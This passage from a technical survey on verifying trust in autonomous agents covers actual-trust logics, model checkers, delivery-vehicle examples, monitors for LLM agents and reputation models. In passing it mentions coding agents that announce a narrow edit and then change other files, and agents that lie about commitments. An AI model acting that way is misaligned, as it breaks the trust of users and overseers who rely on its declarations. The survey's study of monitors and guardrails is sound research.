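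This result makes sense for a job that needs everyone. If three people are needed to carry a piano and one of them doesn't want it moved, nobody should count on the three of them to move it. The result makes less sense when the new member is unnecessary. Suppose a resident of the customer's street has said they oppose evening deliveries but can't stop them. The customer trusts the vehicle but doesn't trust the group made up of the vehicle and the resident, even though the groceries will still arrive. In practice, it may be better to ask whether some part of the group is trusted for the task.

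On the strict reading, a new member can empty the intersection even without objecting, as a charging robot does when it has declared only "the bay is clear". Many useful teammates likewise do their own part without having adopted the whole team's goal. To include them, a modeller would have to use the weaker reading or give every member the overall goal.

Trust doesn't pass from a larger group to a smaller one either, because the smaller group may lack the ability. When the road can close at any step, the vehicle and the environment together can deliver from 4 units, but the vehicle alone can't. Oddly, the definition gives the environment a set of intentions like any other agent's, so the group can be trusted only if the environment declares that it intends the groceries to arrive.

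### The bit transmission problem

Akintunde and colleagues illustrate the definition with a standard puzzle from the logic of knowledge. A sender S tries to send a bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver R over an unreliable line. The sender's local state is the bit, with "ack" added once an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver's local state is the bit, or ε if it has received nothing. This gives six global states: (0, ε), (0, 0) and (0-ack, 0), and the corresponding three for a bit of 1. The statement recack is true in the two states where the receiver has the bit and the sender has the acknowledgement. All the agents, including the line, intend recack.

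According to the longer paper, the sender trusts the receiver to bring about recack from the start, when the state is (0, ε) or (1, ε). The reasoning is that the only state accessible from (0, ε) through the sender's relation ~ₛ is (0, 0), where the receiver has the bit and can acknowledge it.

The definition doesn't imply that, because the paper describes the relation as reflexive, meaning that every state is indistinguishable from itself. The sender's local state is 0 in both (0, ε) and (0, 0), so the sender has to consider both. The table shows the results for a bit of 0, if we generously assume that the line loses nothing.

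| State | What the sender considers possible | Can the receiver secure recack at the next step? | Does the sender trust the receiver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, ε) | (0, ε) and (0, 0) | Not from (0, ε) | No |
| (0, 0) | (0, ε) and (0, 0) | Not from (0, ε) | No |
| (0-ack, 0) | (0-ack, 0) | Yes, it is already true | Yes |

The receiver cannot acknowledge a bit it does not have. Even if it could send an acknowledgement early, recack would be true at the next step only if the sender also sent the bit in the same step, which the coalition cannot ensure because the sender is outside it. By the definition as printed, the sender therefore trusts the receiver only once the acknowledgement has arrived and the task is already done.

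The sender can trust the receiver from the start if strategies can have several steps and the sender has to send, because the bit then arrives in one step and the acknowledgement in the next. Neither change is enough alone. If the sender is free to stay silent, the receiver could wait for ever, and if strategies have only one step, that step leads from (0, ε) only to (0, 0). *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* describes the usual version of the puzzle, in which the sender follows a program that sends the bit in every round until it gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver starts acknowledging in the round after the bit arrives. A modeller could also put the sender in the coalition, since the definition allows a trustor to belong to the group it trusts.

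The formula's truth also depends on whether the line delivers messages. Akintunde and colleagues say that the formula would be false if the line blocked the acknowledgement in every state. In fact, the possibility of losing the next message is enough to make it false, because a strategy has to succeed whatever the environment does. If several steps were allowed, the modeller would have to assume that the line doesn't lose messages for ever for the formula to be true.

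The shorter paper starts from the same situation and states that one can check whether the sender trusts the receiver, but it doesn't give the answer. The longer paper mentions strategies with several steps, which are half of the repair, as a planned extension.

The example is meant to show the limits of judging an agent by its record, but it also shows what a record can add. After a thousand transmissions, a sender can estimate fairly well how often the line loses messages. The model doesn't represent that frequency, so the definition gives the same answer for a line that loses one message in a million as for one that loses half.

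### The argument against relying on history

The argument for basing trust on present ability runs roughly as follows.

1. What an agent can do depends on the present state, including the actions open to it and what it knows.
2. That state can change while the agent's record stays the same, as when a vehicle with a perfect record runs low on charge.
3. A person delegating a particular task needs to know whether the agent will deliver it in this state, and not how it usually does.
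4. A formal model makes it possible to check the agent's present ability, and the agent's declarations show what it intends.
5. So for a particular task, checking ability and intention is a better basis for trust than the record.

Akintunde and colleagues still suggest using records to narrow down the candidates for a task, and say that an intelligent agent could use both kinds of trust. They also accept that reputation works well in predictable settings, such as a closed database where agents follow safe protocols for updates.

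The first three steps are convincing against a customer who looks only at a success rate, but a record can also include the circumstances. A customer who knows how often this vehicle has delivered five kilograms on 4 units of charge is using both its history and its present state. Tomašev and colleagues similarly combine the two, treating reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a private threshold that depends on the context. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fall short for a high-stakes task.

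The fourth step is harder to accept because the model has to be based on some source of information. An engineer who writes that the road takes 3 units probably got the figure from earlier trips. If so, checking tonight's delivery against the model is partly a check against history.

Sometimes an agent can't observe its partner's present state and has only the partner's record to go on. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents solve puzzles with a partner whose answers may be wrong. Checking an answer costs a coin, and leaving it unchecked risks a fatal mistake. The puzzles change from game to game and the agent can't see what its partner sees, so its only reason to check less is an inference that the partner is reliable. The agents checked a partner with a good record far less than one with no record, but a single early failure largely prevented this reduction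 in checking. An agent that insisted on actual trust would never have grounds to skip paying for a check, however good its partner was.

Akintunde and colleagues also cite evidence that people trust machines too much. In a study by Robinette and colleagues, people in emergency evacuations over-trusted robots that they had already seen malfunction. This is weak support for Akintunde and colleagues' argument, because paying more attention to the robots' history would have helped those people.

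The longer paper also claims that verifying actual trust is "less biased" than analysing reputation and past behaviour, but it doesn't define or measure bias. If bias means misjudging the case at hand, the flat battery example supports the claim. If it means treating agents unfairly, verifying actual trust helps newcomers, who can show their ability without a record, but puts agents that are hard to model at a disadvantage. A human courier is harder to model than a delivery vehicle, so a trustor who requires proof of ability will tend to pass over the courier, even one who is more dependable. A mistake in the model also causes bias, because it distorts every judgement based on the model in the same direction.

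### Taking intentions as declared

An able vehicle may already be busy with another job, so Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah use publicly announced commitments as a stand-in for intentions. They argue that giving the trustor full access to the trustee's intentions would conflict with privacy and with encapsulation, the software principle that each component hides its inner workings from other components. Akintunde and colleagues add that working out an agent's true intentions is still an open problem.

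These are good reasons not to demand more than a declaration, but declarations can still be inaccurate. An agent may lie, or it may mean what it says and then do something else. For example, a coding agent can announce that it will change only the faulty file and then edit three others. Many users in Mittal and colleagues' study complained about this kind of overreach.

The intentions in the 2024 definition are also fixed, because each agent has the same declared goals in every state of the system. If the vehicle abandons tonight's order to take a more urgent one, its intentions in the model stay the same, and so does the customer's trust. Only the test of ability adjusts to the current state, although Akintunde and colleagues present trust that does so as a strength of their approach.

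A vehicle can also declare goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose it declares that it intends to deliver to two customers, Ann and Bob, who live in opposite directions. It has enough charge to reach either one at the next step, but not both. The model allows both goals because they aren't negations of each other. If both customers know about the charge and the roads, then by the definition Ann trusts the vehicle to deliver to her and Bob trusts it to deliver to him, even though one of them won't get the delivery.

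*Formal Modeling of Trust in AI-Driven Autonomous Delivery Vehicles* (Altamimi, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2024 paper, addresses part of this problem. In its model, commitment is a yes-or-no variable that can change, with a separate value for each combination of trustor, vehicle and task. Every vehicle starts out untrusted and becomes trusted only after it has committed to the task and the trustor knows about the commitment. A vehicle can take on a task only while it is available, so once it has accepted Ann's delivery, it can't accept Bob's. But the model still doesn't check whether a commitment is genuine. Altamimi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perfect communication and don't deal with malicious agents.

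### Doubt about the state and doubt about the model

The definition handles uncertainty by listing the situations that the trustor can't rule out. This works when the customer doesn't know whether the road is open, but not when the modeller forgot that it could close. Actual trust is only as reliable as this list, which the trustor can't check using the definition.

Akintunde and colleagues say their framework can include machine learning in systems where a neural network handles perception and a conventional program chooses the actions. This could cover a vehicle that uses a network to recognise a closed road. The framework is much less useful for an LLM agent, because the network also chooses the agent's actions.

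Listing possibilities without saying how likely they are also makes trust all-or-nothing. If the customer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the road is closed, the vehicle with 4 units fails the test just as a vehicle with a flat battery does. This differs greatly from the ordinary idea of trust. Jacovi and colleagues held that trust requires perceived risk, but a trustor with actual trust has ruled out every situation where the trustee couldn't deliver, so the only remaining risk is that the trustee won't do what it can.

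*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) had already offered a graded alternative. It defines trust as one agent's subjective evaluation of another's ability to complete a task, and attaches probabilities to that evaluation. Its logic has separate operators for trust in a trustee's competence and trust in its disposition, much like Castelfranchi and Falcone's two main beliefs. A customer who is 95% sure that the vehicle can get through would have competence trust at a threshold of 90%, but not at 99%. The model is more demanding because it needs probabilities and an account of how agents' goals and intentions change. Checking formulas of the full logic is undecidable, although parts of it are decidable.

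Akintunde and colleagues leave degrees of trust to future work. They suggest that a trustor might place more trust in a group that can deliver at the next step than in one that needs several steps. However, the number of steps is a poor measure of how likely a plan is to succeed. Charging first and then taking the detour takes more steps than setting out at once on a road that may be closed, but it is much more likely to succeed. Altamimi and colleagues still treat each part of trust as true or false, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

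### Evidence that the definition helps

None of the papers that develop actual trust reports a test of whether using it helps trustors make better decisions. The 2024 papers illustrate the idea with the bit transmission problem and leave empirical evaluation for later. Altamimi and colleagues proved properties of their model but didn't test it on real deliveries. A useful experiment would give one group of dispatchers the vehicles' past success rates and another group the vehicles' current charge, load and commitments, then compare how many deliveries each group completed.

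In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, Salehi Fathabadi has since questioned how much proofs affect trust. The paper's example is a train control system that engineers have proved will never cause a collision under specified track conditions. Its operators may still distrust it because they can't see why it makes particular decisions, and may override it in ways that make the railway less safe. Salehi Fathabadi calls for studies that link the formal properties of robots to the trust people place in them.

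Another position paper, *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (Salehi Fathabadi, 2026), criticises the "static trust fallacy", the habit of modelling trust as fixed when people's trust grows with success, falls after failure and sometimes recovers. The paper sketches a logic for checking whether trust adapts as it should. Its basic formula requires that whenever a user takes in new evidence about a system, the user's trust eventually changes according to a given rule. The formula sets no deadline for this change, so a user who ignored ten failed deliveries and reconsidered after the eleventh could still satisfy it. The paper reports no implementation or experiment.

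The two ideas serve different purposes, so this doesn't necessarily mean giving up actual trust. Checking the battery is the better way to decide about tonight's order. But if a vehicle passes that check every evening and the groceries keep failing to arrive, the customer learns that the check is flawed.

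## Model checkers and provers: what they prove about an agent

A person can work out by hand whether one vehicle on one road can deliver, but a fleet with dozens of customers needs software. A model checker takes a finite model and a formula, and examines every state the model can reach. A theorem prover derives a property from the model's definitions, so one proof can cover any number of vehicles. Researchers have used both kinds of tool to check trust. The tools differ most in what the user has to supply, which matters because they don't check whether the supplied facts are true.

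### MCMAS and the logic of ability

Akintunde and colleagues define actual trust in ATLK, a logic of ability and knowledge, and suggest verifying it with MCMAS, an open-source model checker for that logic. The user writes a text file that lists each agent's variables, actions, protocol and transition rules, the possible starting states, and the formulas to check (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, *MCMAS*, 2015).

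Small choices in this file can change the answer. One agent can't see another agent's variables, so if the customer has an app that displays the battery's charge, the modeller has to store the reading in the environment and mark it as visible to the customer. Rules also have to keep numbers within their limits. If a charger adds 2 units to a battery that holds 6 and already has 5, a rule without a cap gives 7. MCMAS forces the value back into the permitted range, which can produce behaviour the modeller never intended. An optional check detects this error.

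MCMAS then works in three steps.

1. It begins with the starting states and keeps adding the states that are one step further on, until it finds no new ones.
2. It takes the formula apart and, working from the innermost part outwards, finds the set of states in which each part is true.
3. It reports that the whole formula is true if the final set includes every starting state.

Suppose the battery has either 4 units or none, and the road is either open or closed all evening, which gives four starting states. The formula K꜀⟪vehicle⟫X delivered means that the customer c knows the vehicle can deliver at the next step. MCMAS first finds that the vehicle can do so only with 4 units and an open road. It then rejects every state that the customer can't distinguish from one where the vehicle would fail. If the customer can see neither the battery nor the road, no state is left, so the formula is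 false in all four.

MCMAS can also return a counterexample, here a state that the customer can't rule out and in which the vehicle can't deliver, such as "4 units, road closed". This is more useful than a "no" alone because it identifies something the customer could find out. If the formula is true, someone still has to look up the vehicle's declared goals to complete the test of actual trust, because ATLK has no operator for intention.

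When a formula about ability is true, MCMAS can often return a witness, which contains a strategy that works. Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about a general, Tian Ji, who races his three horses against a king's. The king's fast, medium and slow horses each beat the general's horse of the same class, but the general knows that the king will run his horses from fastest to slowest. In the witness, the general runs his slow horse against the king's fast one, his fast horse against the medium one and his medium horse against the slow one, and wins two of the three races.

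By default, MCMAS lets an agent act differently in states that the agent can't tell apart, so it would report that the robber who doesn't know the code can open the banker's safe. An option limits agents to uniform strategies, and the formula then counts as true only if a single uniform strategy satisfies it from every starting state. With this option, MCMAS reports that the robber can't open the safe if the starting states include both possible codes, but that he can if they include only the real one, because a lucky guess then counts as a strategy. The starting states must therefore include every code the robber considers possible for the option to test whether he knows what to do.

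Lomuscio and colleagues also model the bit transmission problem, and add a fairness condition that requires the line to work in both directions infinitely often. In their model, once the acknowledgement has arrived, the sender always knows that the receiver knows the bit. But the bit never becomes common knowledge, which would require both to know it, both to know that they both know it, and so on without end. A team that has to coordinate over an unreliable line can therefore receive every message it needs and still lack common knowledge of the plan.

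### Trust logics translated for NuSMV

In *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues treat trust as a basic operator instead of deriving it from ability. T(i, j, φ) means that agent i trusts agent j to bring about φ. In their model, each agent's local state contains an entry for every other agent. A state is trust-accessible if it is reachable from the present one and i's entry for j is the same in both. T(i, j, φ) is true if φ holds in every trust-accessible state other than the present one.

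The modeller supplies these entries, and the definition does not require j to have an action that leads to φ. Suppose a vehicle is stuck at the depot with a flat battery and nothing else in the model can change. No other state is reachable, so φ holds vacuously in every accessible state, and the customer counts as trusting the vehicle to deliver even though it can't.

The approach is better suited to working out how trust combines and spreads. The logic has operators for trust that everyone in a group shares, trust distributed among the members, and trust passed along a chain. For example, suppose a customer trusts the vehicle to arrive by seven, and the shop trusts it to keep the ice cream frozen if it arrives by seven. The customer and the shop then have distributed trust in the vehicle to deliver frozen ice cream, even if neither has that trust alone.

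Drawel and colleagues check these formulas by translating them for NuSMV, an established model checker for ordinary temporal logic. For each pair of states that the trust relation connects, their program adds a specially labelled state between them, joined to each by an arrow. The trust formula becomes a statement about where the labelled states lead. The program also adds a condition to every ordinary formula that excludes the labelled states, so that the added steps don't count as real events. The translated model is less than three times the size of the original.

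They added the labels because an earlier translation was unsound. It represented trust with plain arrows, which NuSMV couldn't distinguish from real transitions. If a customer's trust connected "vehicle at depot" to "delivered", the translated model would contain a one-step delivery, even if the real trip took three steps. NuSMV would have checked the translated model correctly, but its result would have been wrong for the original model.

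Drawel and colleagues tested their method on an ordering protocol for buyers and sellers. They checked, for example, whether the protocol can reach a state in which every member of a group trusts the seller to make delivery possible. A positive result shows that this follows from the protocol and the trust entries, but not that the seller has any goods. Later logics can express more, but their results still depend on the protocol and the trust entries. Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki (2022), in *Quantitative Group Trust*, add degrees of trust within a group, and *Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* adds commitments, with new algorithms for MCMAS.

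### Too many states

Suppose a delivery vehicle has seven possible charge levels, can be in either of two places, and is either loaded or empty. That gives 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 states. Two vehicles have 28² = 784 joint states, and ten have 28¹⁰, or about 300 trillion. A program that checked a million states a second would need more than nine years to check them all. This growth in the number of states is called state explosion.

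MCMAS and NuSMV reduce the problem by handling sets of states together. They store each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact network of yes-or-no questions. For example, "the first vehicle is at the depot" covers about 150 trillion of the fleet's states, but the diagram describes them with only one question. How much this helps depends heavily on the order of the questions. In a version of the horse-racing puzzle with 40 horses, Lomuscio and colleagues found that MCMAS took 224 seconds with one ordering and failed to finish within 24 hours with another.

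In *Automatic Transformation-Based Model Checking of Multi-agent Systems*, Laarej (2020) built a tool for the NuSMV route and compared it with MCMAS-T, a version of MCMAS with trust operators. The table combines those results with the largest run by Drawel and colleagues.

| Case study | Software | Agents | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering protocol, trust formulas | NuSMV with translation | 66 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1,841 s |
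| Ordering protocol, commitment formulas | NuSMV with translation | 66 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.12 s |
| Insurance claims, trust formulas | NuSMV with translation | 42 | 9.7 × 10⁶ | 210 s |
| Insurance claims, trust formulas | MCMAS-T | 42 | 9.7 × 10⁶ | 3,334 s |
| Insurance claims, trust formulas | NuSMV with translation | 63 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 792 s |
| Aircraft landing gear | NuSMV with translation | 35 | 1.4 × 10⁶ | 0.19 s |

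The number of states is a poor predictor of how long a check takes. The two runs of the ordering protocol have the same number of agents and states, but one took more than 15,000 times as long as the other. The huge counts come from very regular models. In Laarej's figures for the ordering protocol, every three extra agents multiply the number of states by five, so 66 agents give 5²², or 2.4 × 10¹⁵. Decision diagrams tend to compress such repetition well. A team of five people and agents who all do different jobs could be harder to check than such a model.

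In the insurance case, NuSMV was about 16 times as fast as MCMAS-T with 42 agents, and with 49 agents MCMAS-T had produced no result after about a day. Laarej's conclusion that MCMAS in general can't handle more than about 10⁷ states is too sweeping, because Lomuscio and colleagues report checking business services with up to 10¹² states without difficulty. In one of their case studies, a software purchase with about a million states, MCMAS took only seconds to verify that, as long as the client keeps to the contract, it knows that either the system is properly installed or somebody will pay a penalty.

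Some newer tools avoid part of the search. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers MCMAS-P, an experimental version of MCMAS for systems with an unlimited number of agents. STV ("strategic verifier"), from researchers at the Polish Academy of Sciences, is designed for agents that see only part of the state. It can run two easier checks before searching through uniform strategies. If the agents couldn't succeed even with a full view of the state, they can't succeed with a partial one. If they pass a stricter test that is quicker to compute, they have a uniform strategy. The search is necessary only if neither check gives an answer, as with the robber, who could open the safe if he could see the code.

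Many model checkers work with only one kind of model and one family of logics, and are hard to extend. VITAMIN, which Angelo Ferrando and Vadim Malvone introduced in 2024, keeps models and logics in separate modules, so researchers can add a new logic without building another tool. That would make it well suited to trying out a trust operator, although a new module wouldn't make a hard logic easier to check.

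### Probabilities for competence and disposition

PRTL*, the logic of Huang and colleagues, is for cases where a trustor can't be certain what the trustee can do or wants to do. The user supplies a game in which chance can affect the result of each action, and describes each agent's possible goals and intentions. The user also supplies preference functions, which give the probabilities one agent assigns to another's goals and intentions.

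Huang and colleagues use a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn their 15 dollars into 40. He can then share it, so that each has 20, or keep it all. If Alice doesn't invest, they both keep what they started with.

To see how the two trust operators differ, suppose Alice is 70% sure that Bob, given his goals, can only intend to share the money. She thinks there is a 30% chance that he could intend either to share it or to keep it.

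- **Competence trust** requires that Bob have some intention under which he shares. He has one in both cases, so Alice's competence trust is 1.
- **Disposition trust** requires that Bob share under every intention open to him. That is true only in the first case, so Alice's disposition trust is 0.7.

Alice can use the second number to decide whether to invest. Even if Bob keeps everything whenever he has the choice, she will receive an average of 0.7 × 20 = 14 dollars, which is more than the 10 she has now. She would break even at a disposition trust of 0.5.

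Modelling beliefs this way makes the logic much harder to check. Beliefs in PRTL* depend on everything an agent has seen, so two visits to the same physical state can leave it with different beliefs. The checker must therefore handle an endlessly branching tree of histories, which is why the full logic is undecidable. Restricting the logic and the system can make the problem decidable, and in some cases tractable. Even then, the result depends on the probabilities in the preference functions. If Alice's 70% is too optimistic, the model checker will still use it to calculate her trust.

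### Event-B and the Rodin prover

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah used Event-B, a method in which an engineer starts with a simple model and adds detail in stages called refinements. At each stage, the Rodin toolset generates proof obligations, which are statements the engineer has to prove. Rodin discharges an obligation when it finds a proof.

The model keeps a list of trust relations, each consisting of a trustor, a group of trustees and a task. An event called "trust" adds an entry to the list if its conditions, called guards, are true. The guards build up over three stages.

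1. **Ability:** the group can deliver the task.
2. **Knowledge:** the trustor knows the abilities of every member of the group.
3. **Commitment:** the group has committed to doing this task for this trustor.

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah report two proof obligations, which Rodin discharged automatically. One is that the event never makes an agent trust itself. This holds because the event adds an entry to the list only when the trustor is outside the trusted group, so if the list had no self-trust before the event, it has none after. The model already guarantees this by dividing all agents into trustors and trustees, with no overlap. That division is awkward for a mixed team, where a person and an agent may each rely on the other at different times.

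The other obligation concerns "trust deadlock", in which a trustor has nobody to trust with a task. Rodin proved that if every trustor has a suitable group for every task before the event, this is still true afterwards, because the event only adds entries and so can't remove a suitable group. The proof doesn't show that such a group exists in the first place, so a customer with only one vehicle, whose battery is flat, could still have nobody to trust with the task.

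A variable in the model lists which groups can deliver which task, and the guard checks that list. The model can't calculate the answer itself because it doesn't represent battery, load or road. If an engineer lists a vehicle with a flat battery as able to deliver, Rodin will still discharge the same two proof obligations. The list also links each group to only one task, so a vehicle listed for groceries can't also be listed for parcels.

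The third stage's guard is also circular in the published listing. It requires a commitment before the event can add an entry to the trust list, but commitments exist only for entries already on the list. Taken literally, the event can't add anything new. Altamimi and colleagues' later model avoids this by letting a vehicle commit to a task before anyone trusts it.

Unlike model checking, Rodin's proofs don't depend on the number of agents, so a larger fleet causes no state explosion. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah propose connecting Event-B to ATL. An ATL model checker could then determine which vehicles can deliver, and Rodin could prove that the rules for trusting them are consistent.

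### Agents that learn their behaviour

All these methods need a description of how agents choose their actions. For an agent controlled by a neural network, the description is the network itself, which is exact but very hard to analyse. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2022) verifies the network and its environment as a closed loop, in which the network's action changes the environment and the changed environment becomes the network's next input.

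A tiny example shows how this works. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a barrier, and a network with a single unit decides how many metres to move at each step:

move = max(0, 0.5 × distance − 0.5)

The vehicle starts 3 to 5 metres away and can slip up to half a metre in either direction at every step. A verifier has to consider every starting distance and every slip, so it works with ranges.

| Step | Shortest possible distance | Longest possible distance |
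|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 m | 5 m |
| 1 | 1.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 2 | 0.75 m | 2.75 m |
| 3 | 0.25 m | 2.375 m |
| 4 | −0.25 m | below 2.375 m |

The vehicle can't hit the barrier in the first three steps, but it can on the fourth. In the counterexample, the vehicle starts 3 metres away and slips forward half a metre at each step. A proof limited to three steps would have been correct, but it would not have covered the step where the crash happens.

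Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues also look a fixed number of steps ahead, because they proved that whether such a system can ever reach a given state is undecidable. They translate the network and environment into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem with good solvers. Their test cases include an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each unit like those in the example can be on or off, so 50 units over four steps have 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations. Solvers can discard most of these without examining them individually, but the method is still practical only for networks far smaller than a language model. An LLM agent also reads files and web pages, and nobody can write down all the text it might encounter.

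Researchers build simplified models of LLM agents from their logged behavior. *Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) groups an agent's logged situations into a manageable number of states and estimates how often the agent moves from each state to each of the others. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state, and the system intervenes if that chance is too high.

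For example, suppose the logs of a coding agent show that after 2% of its edits it goes on to change a file it should have left alone. After the other 98% it runs the tests, and half of those test runs lead to another edit while the rest end the task. The probability p of an unsafe change at some point in the task is then:

p = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 × p, so p ≈ 0.039

The calculation is exact, but the 2% is an estimate. If it comes from two unsafe changes after 100 edits, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which puts p between about 0.5% and 13%. The model also assumes that the agent's next move depends only on its present state, but an LLM agent's can depend on anything in its context, including an instruction from an hour ago.

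An engineer can avoid modelling the network by checking the software around it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025) lets users write rules with a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as blocking a command. Suppose a rule blocks every attempt to delete a database without a person's approval. The engineer can model the LLM as an agent that may issue any command at any time, and prove that no sequence of commands deletes a database without that approval. The proof then holds for any LLM that can act only through this software.

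Modelling an agent as free to issue any command works well for proving that it can't do something harmful, but very badly for proving that it can do its job. Such an agent would count as able to repair a fault even if the LLM couldn't find the right edit.

### The model and the deployed agent

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof applies to a model of the agent, not to the deployed agent. Suppose an engineer's model assumes that a road takes 3 units of charge, but the trip takes 5 on a freezing night. The proof that a vehicle with 4 units can deliver is correct for the model, but the real vehicle runs out of charge before it reaches the customer.

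Engineers can reduce this risk by generating the model from the system itself. Lomuscio and colleagues describe compilers that turn descriptions of business services and security protocols into input for MCMAS. For the security protocols, MCMAS confirmed known bugs and produced counterexamples showing how an attacker could exploit them. Webster, Dennis and Fisher (2009), in *Model-Checking Auctions, Coalitions and Trust*, wrote auction agents in a programming language based on beliefs and goals, and verified properties of the programs directly. This avoids mistakes in copying a program into a model by hand. It doesn't help with the battery or the weather, and it works only if the agent's decisions are written as a program that a model checker can analyse.

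Another way is to build in a margin for error. A modeller who is unsure what the road, the weather or other people might do should allow for too many possibilities, because a vehicle that can deliver in all of those cases can deliver in the real ones. Jamroga, Kim and Kurpiewski do something similar for a decentralised form of AI by modelling malicious participants as well as well-behaved ones. For the vehicle's own actions, the modeller should do the opposite and leave out any that are in doubt. Including an action the vehicle doesn't have can make it look able to deliver when it isn't, whereas leaving out a real one can only make it look less able than it is.

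The strongest check is to compare the model with the running system. A monitor can record the vehicle's charge before and after each trip and test whether the model allows that change. If the model allows a loss of 3 units and the monitor records 5, the proof no longer applies to this vehicle, and the engineer has to correct the model and run the check again. The comparison also works for LLM agents. For example, a monitor can test whether the logged commands match the transitions in a model learned from earlier logs.

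But as Laarej points out, monitoring covers only the executions that take place. A mismatch can show that the model is wrong, but it may come too late for a customer whose groceries are already on the way. Even a model that has matched every trip so far may fail on the first icy night. After 300 trips without a mismatch, an engineer can be about 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 1% of trips, provided that future trips resemble the earlier ones. The engineer is then still relying on a past record, which now covers the model's accuracy as well as the vehicle's performance.

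## Past record and credentials

A trustor can also use an agent's past record without first building a model. Reputation is evidence from an agent's past tasks, whether the trustor saw the results or heard about them from others. A credential is a signed statement about an agent, for example that it has a particular skill. A trustor that meets an unfamiliar agent online often has little other evidence.

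### The beta model

In *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), Jøsang and Ismail turn a record into a probability. Their method treats the agent as having an unknown success rate p, and starts by considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the likelihood of each value is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. This is called a beta distribution, and its average is:

expected success rate = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

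The formula adds one success and one failure to every agent's record, so a delivery vehicle with 47 successes and 3 failures has an expected success rate of 48/52, or about 0.92.

If the battery is flat tonight, the expected success rate is still 0.92, because s and f haven't changed. If the customer books the vehicle anyway and the groceries don't arrive, the rate falls only to 48/53, or about 0.91. Recording low-battery trips separately would help. Suppose the vehicle has set out on a low battery only twice and failed both times. Its expected success rate on such trips is (0 + 1)/(0 + 2 + 2) = 0.25. But two trips are very little evidence, and somebody still has to check the battery to know which rate applies tonight.

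Agents can also have the same score based on very different amounts of evidence. A vehicle with 11 successes and no failures scores 12/13, which equals the 48/52 of the vehicle with 50 deliveries. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) therefore adds a measure of confidence, the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is about 0.99 for the vehicle with 50 deliveries, 0.90 for the one with 11, and 0.2 for one with no deliveries.

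### Weighing other people's reports

TRAVOS is a trust model for software agents that may lie to each other. A trustor begins with its own experience and consults witnesses only if its confidence is too low. Each witness reports how many successes and failures it has seen, and the trustor adds these counts to its own. The total is as good as first-hand experience if the witnesses are honest, they judge success as the trustor does, and the trustee treats everyone alike.

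Simply adding up witnesses' reports lets a witness sway the estimate by exaggerating its number of interactions. In one of Teacy and colleagues' examples, the estimated success rate is 0.66, based on about 800 interactions. Adding a report from a witness who claims about 10,000 interactions with a success rate of 0.50 lowers the combined estimate to 0.51.

TRAVOS guards against this by comparing each witness's earlier reports with what the trustor later experienced. Suppose a neighbour reports that a vehicle's success rate is 0.7. The customer looks back at 20 deliveries for which the neighbour had given a figure between 0.6 and 0.8, and finds that 14 arrived. By the beta model, the probability that the true rate behind such reports lies in that range is 0.69. TRAVOS uses this as the neighbour's accuracy and moves the new report towards the neutral value of 0.5:

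0.5 + 0.69 × (0.7 − 0.5) ≈ 0.64

It also makes the report count as fewer deliveries. If only 4 of the 20 had arrived, the neighbour's accuracy would be close to zero and the customer would ignore the report.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulation with 101 service providers and 20 witnesses. Its estimates were better than assuming a rate of 0.5 for every provider when half of the witnesses lied as misleadingly as they could, but worse when all of them did. TRAVOS also needs time to learn which witnesses to believe. When half were liars and the trustor had only ten earlier dealings with each witness, adding their reports made its estimates worse for a while than using the trustor's own experience alone.

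FIRE, another model from Southampton, draws on more kinds of evidence. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, combine four sources:

- the trustor's own ratings of the trustee;
- ratings from witnesses, whom the trustor finds by asking its acquaintances, who may refer it to theirs;
- rules about roles, such as expecting complete honesty from an agent with the same owner;
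- references that the trustee collects from past customers and presents itself.

Ratings run from −1 to +1, and older ones count for less. A user might give a five-day-old rating half the weight of one from today. FIRE then averages the sources, weighting each by its reliability, which is higher when a source has many recent ratings that agree.

References are useful because they are available immediately. Huynh and colleagues simulated 100 providers and 500 customers. Customers who used references did better after five interactions than customers who relied on their own experience did after more than 100. However, the researchers assumed that everyone was honest, and they acknowledge that a trustee will show only its best references.

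FIRE's measure of reliability makes this selection harder to notice, because an agent's best ratings tend to agree closely. Suppose a customer's own few ratings of a vehicle average 0.2, with a reliability of 0.2, and the vehicle's references average 0.9, with a reliability of 0.8. If the user gives both sources equal importance, the result is:

(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.76

The customer's own disappointing experience hardly counts. A user can correct for this by giving references less weight, but has to decide how much less.

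### What records catch

The best argument for using an agent's record is that it requires no model of the agent and includes failures that nobody thought to model. Suppose a vehicle's cargo hatch jams in wet weather, but the engineer's model leaves out the hatch. A model checker will report that the vehicle can deliver on a rainy night, while the vehicle's record will show a run of failures. This advantage matters even more for a coding agent because it is much harder to model, and anyone with access to a project's history can count how many of the agent's repairs worked.

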